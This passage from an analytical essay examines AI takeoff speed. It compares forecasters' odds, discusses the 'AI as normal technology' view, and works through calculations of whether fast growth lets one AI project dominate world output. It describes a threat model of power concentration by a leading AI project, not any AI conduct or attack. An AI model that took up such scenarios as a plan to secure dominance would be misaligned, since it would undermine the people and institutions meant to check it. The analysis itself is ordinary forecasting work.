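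Both kinds of takeoff in Christiano's test require at least one year of growth above 15%. The median superforecaster therefore gave at most a 2.5% chance to any takeoff by 2100. This is compatible with Christiano's odds of 70% for slow and 30% for fast, which add up to 100% and so are conditional on a takeoff happening. Quoting the two sets of numbers together would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters doubted slow takeoff in particular, rather than explosive growth in general.

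Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak. For example, a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti produces growth that rises above 20% under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so each side can find support in it. People then fall back on beliefs they formed from a lifetime of evidence that has little to do with AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, don't fit neatly into any column of the 2021 table. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert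 reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

Their position develops an argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The position implies a slow impact takeoff but not necessarily a low mature growth rate. In medicine, for example, Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could speed up clinical trials to keep pace with drug discovery. If regulators succeeded, the economy's eventual growth rate would depend partly on reforms that nobody has designed yet.

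### Does faster growth concentrate power?

People care about takeoff speed partly because it affects who will control advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten associates a slow takeoff with competition among many companies and governments, and a fast one with complete control by whoever has the first AI. On that view, people who expect a slow takeoff should put more effort into influencing governments and companies, and those who expect a fast one should solve the technical problems in advance. But this advice depends on how abruptly AI arrives rather than how fast the economy grows later. Hanson expects extremely fast growth but many competing AIs, so the advice for a slow takeoff would suit his scenario better.

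*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* nevertheless argues that faster growth makes control by a few projects more likely, because leaders can pull ahead more quickly than others can imitate them. Leaders also gain more from keeping inventions secret and using them to make further improvements than from selling them, and the rest of society has less time to respond. The paper adds that growth has no direct effect on the concentration of control, because no project would have a better chance to pull ahead if everything sped up equally.

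A calculation shows how much depends on that condition. If a follower reaches each level of output *L* years after the leader, and output doubles every *D* years, the leader's output is always 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's. The table starts with a six-month lead in an economy whose output doubles every 23 years.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage if the lead stays at six months | Leader's advantage if the lead shrinks in proportion |
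|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 41% | 1.5% |
| 1 month | 64 times the output | 1.5% |

Fast growth turns a small lead into an overwhelming one only if AI speeds up invention more than it speeds up copying. The project expects AI development to speed up more than the rest of the economy. That is plausible, but the leader's competitors would also be AI developers, so their work would speed up too. Whether they can keep up probably depends more on secrecy and the cost of computing power than on the speed of growth.

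Slow growth can also concentrate power if one project keeps growing faster than the others. If a company grows by 6% a year and its rivals grow by 3%, its size relative to theirs doubles in about 25 years. But if every company doubles in size each year, their relative sizes stay the same.

Fast growth may even be a result of concentration. Suppose one project controls 1% of world output and doubles its own output every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World growth is only 4% in the first year. After seven years, the project controls just over half of world output, and the world economy grows by 53% over the following year. By the time growth looks explosive, the project is already dominant, and its advantage over everyone else has caused both. The world economy would approach the same growth rate if a thousand competing companies owned the project's machines, so the mature growth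 rate can't be used to tell whether one project dominates.

In the project's summary of people's views, Hanson and Christiano both expect very fast growth and many comparably powerful AIs. Yudkowsky is the only one of the four people covered who expects power to be concentrated, and the only one who expects a sudden jump in ability around HLMI. Four positions can't establish that such a jump concentrates power, but the project's reasoning supports the connection, because one AI project would presumably make the jump first, whatever the economy did afterwards. High fixed costs could also leave only a few leaders even if progress were gradual.

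Wealth could also become more concentrated without fast growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, economists expect growth of only 3.5%, yet they expect the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last reached in 1939. This is weak evidence about control of AI, because a tenth of the population is a much larger group than a few AI projects.

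The growth rate matters most for institutions that can't speed up. If the continuous growth rates of the company and its rivals were ten times as high, the company would double its relative size in two and a half years instead of 25. In that time, a competition authority that needed two years for each case could complete only one case instead of twelve. This is the best argument for a direct link between growth and concentration, although it would be weaker if authorities used AI to work faster.

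If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions limit the pace of change, the economy could grow that fast only after institutions had adapted or lost their power to slow it down. Only if they had adapted might they be able to restrain a dominant project.
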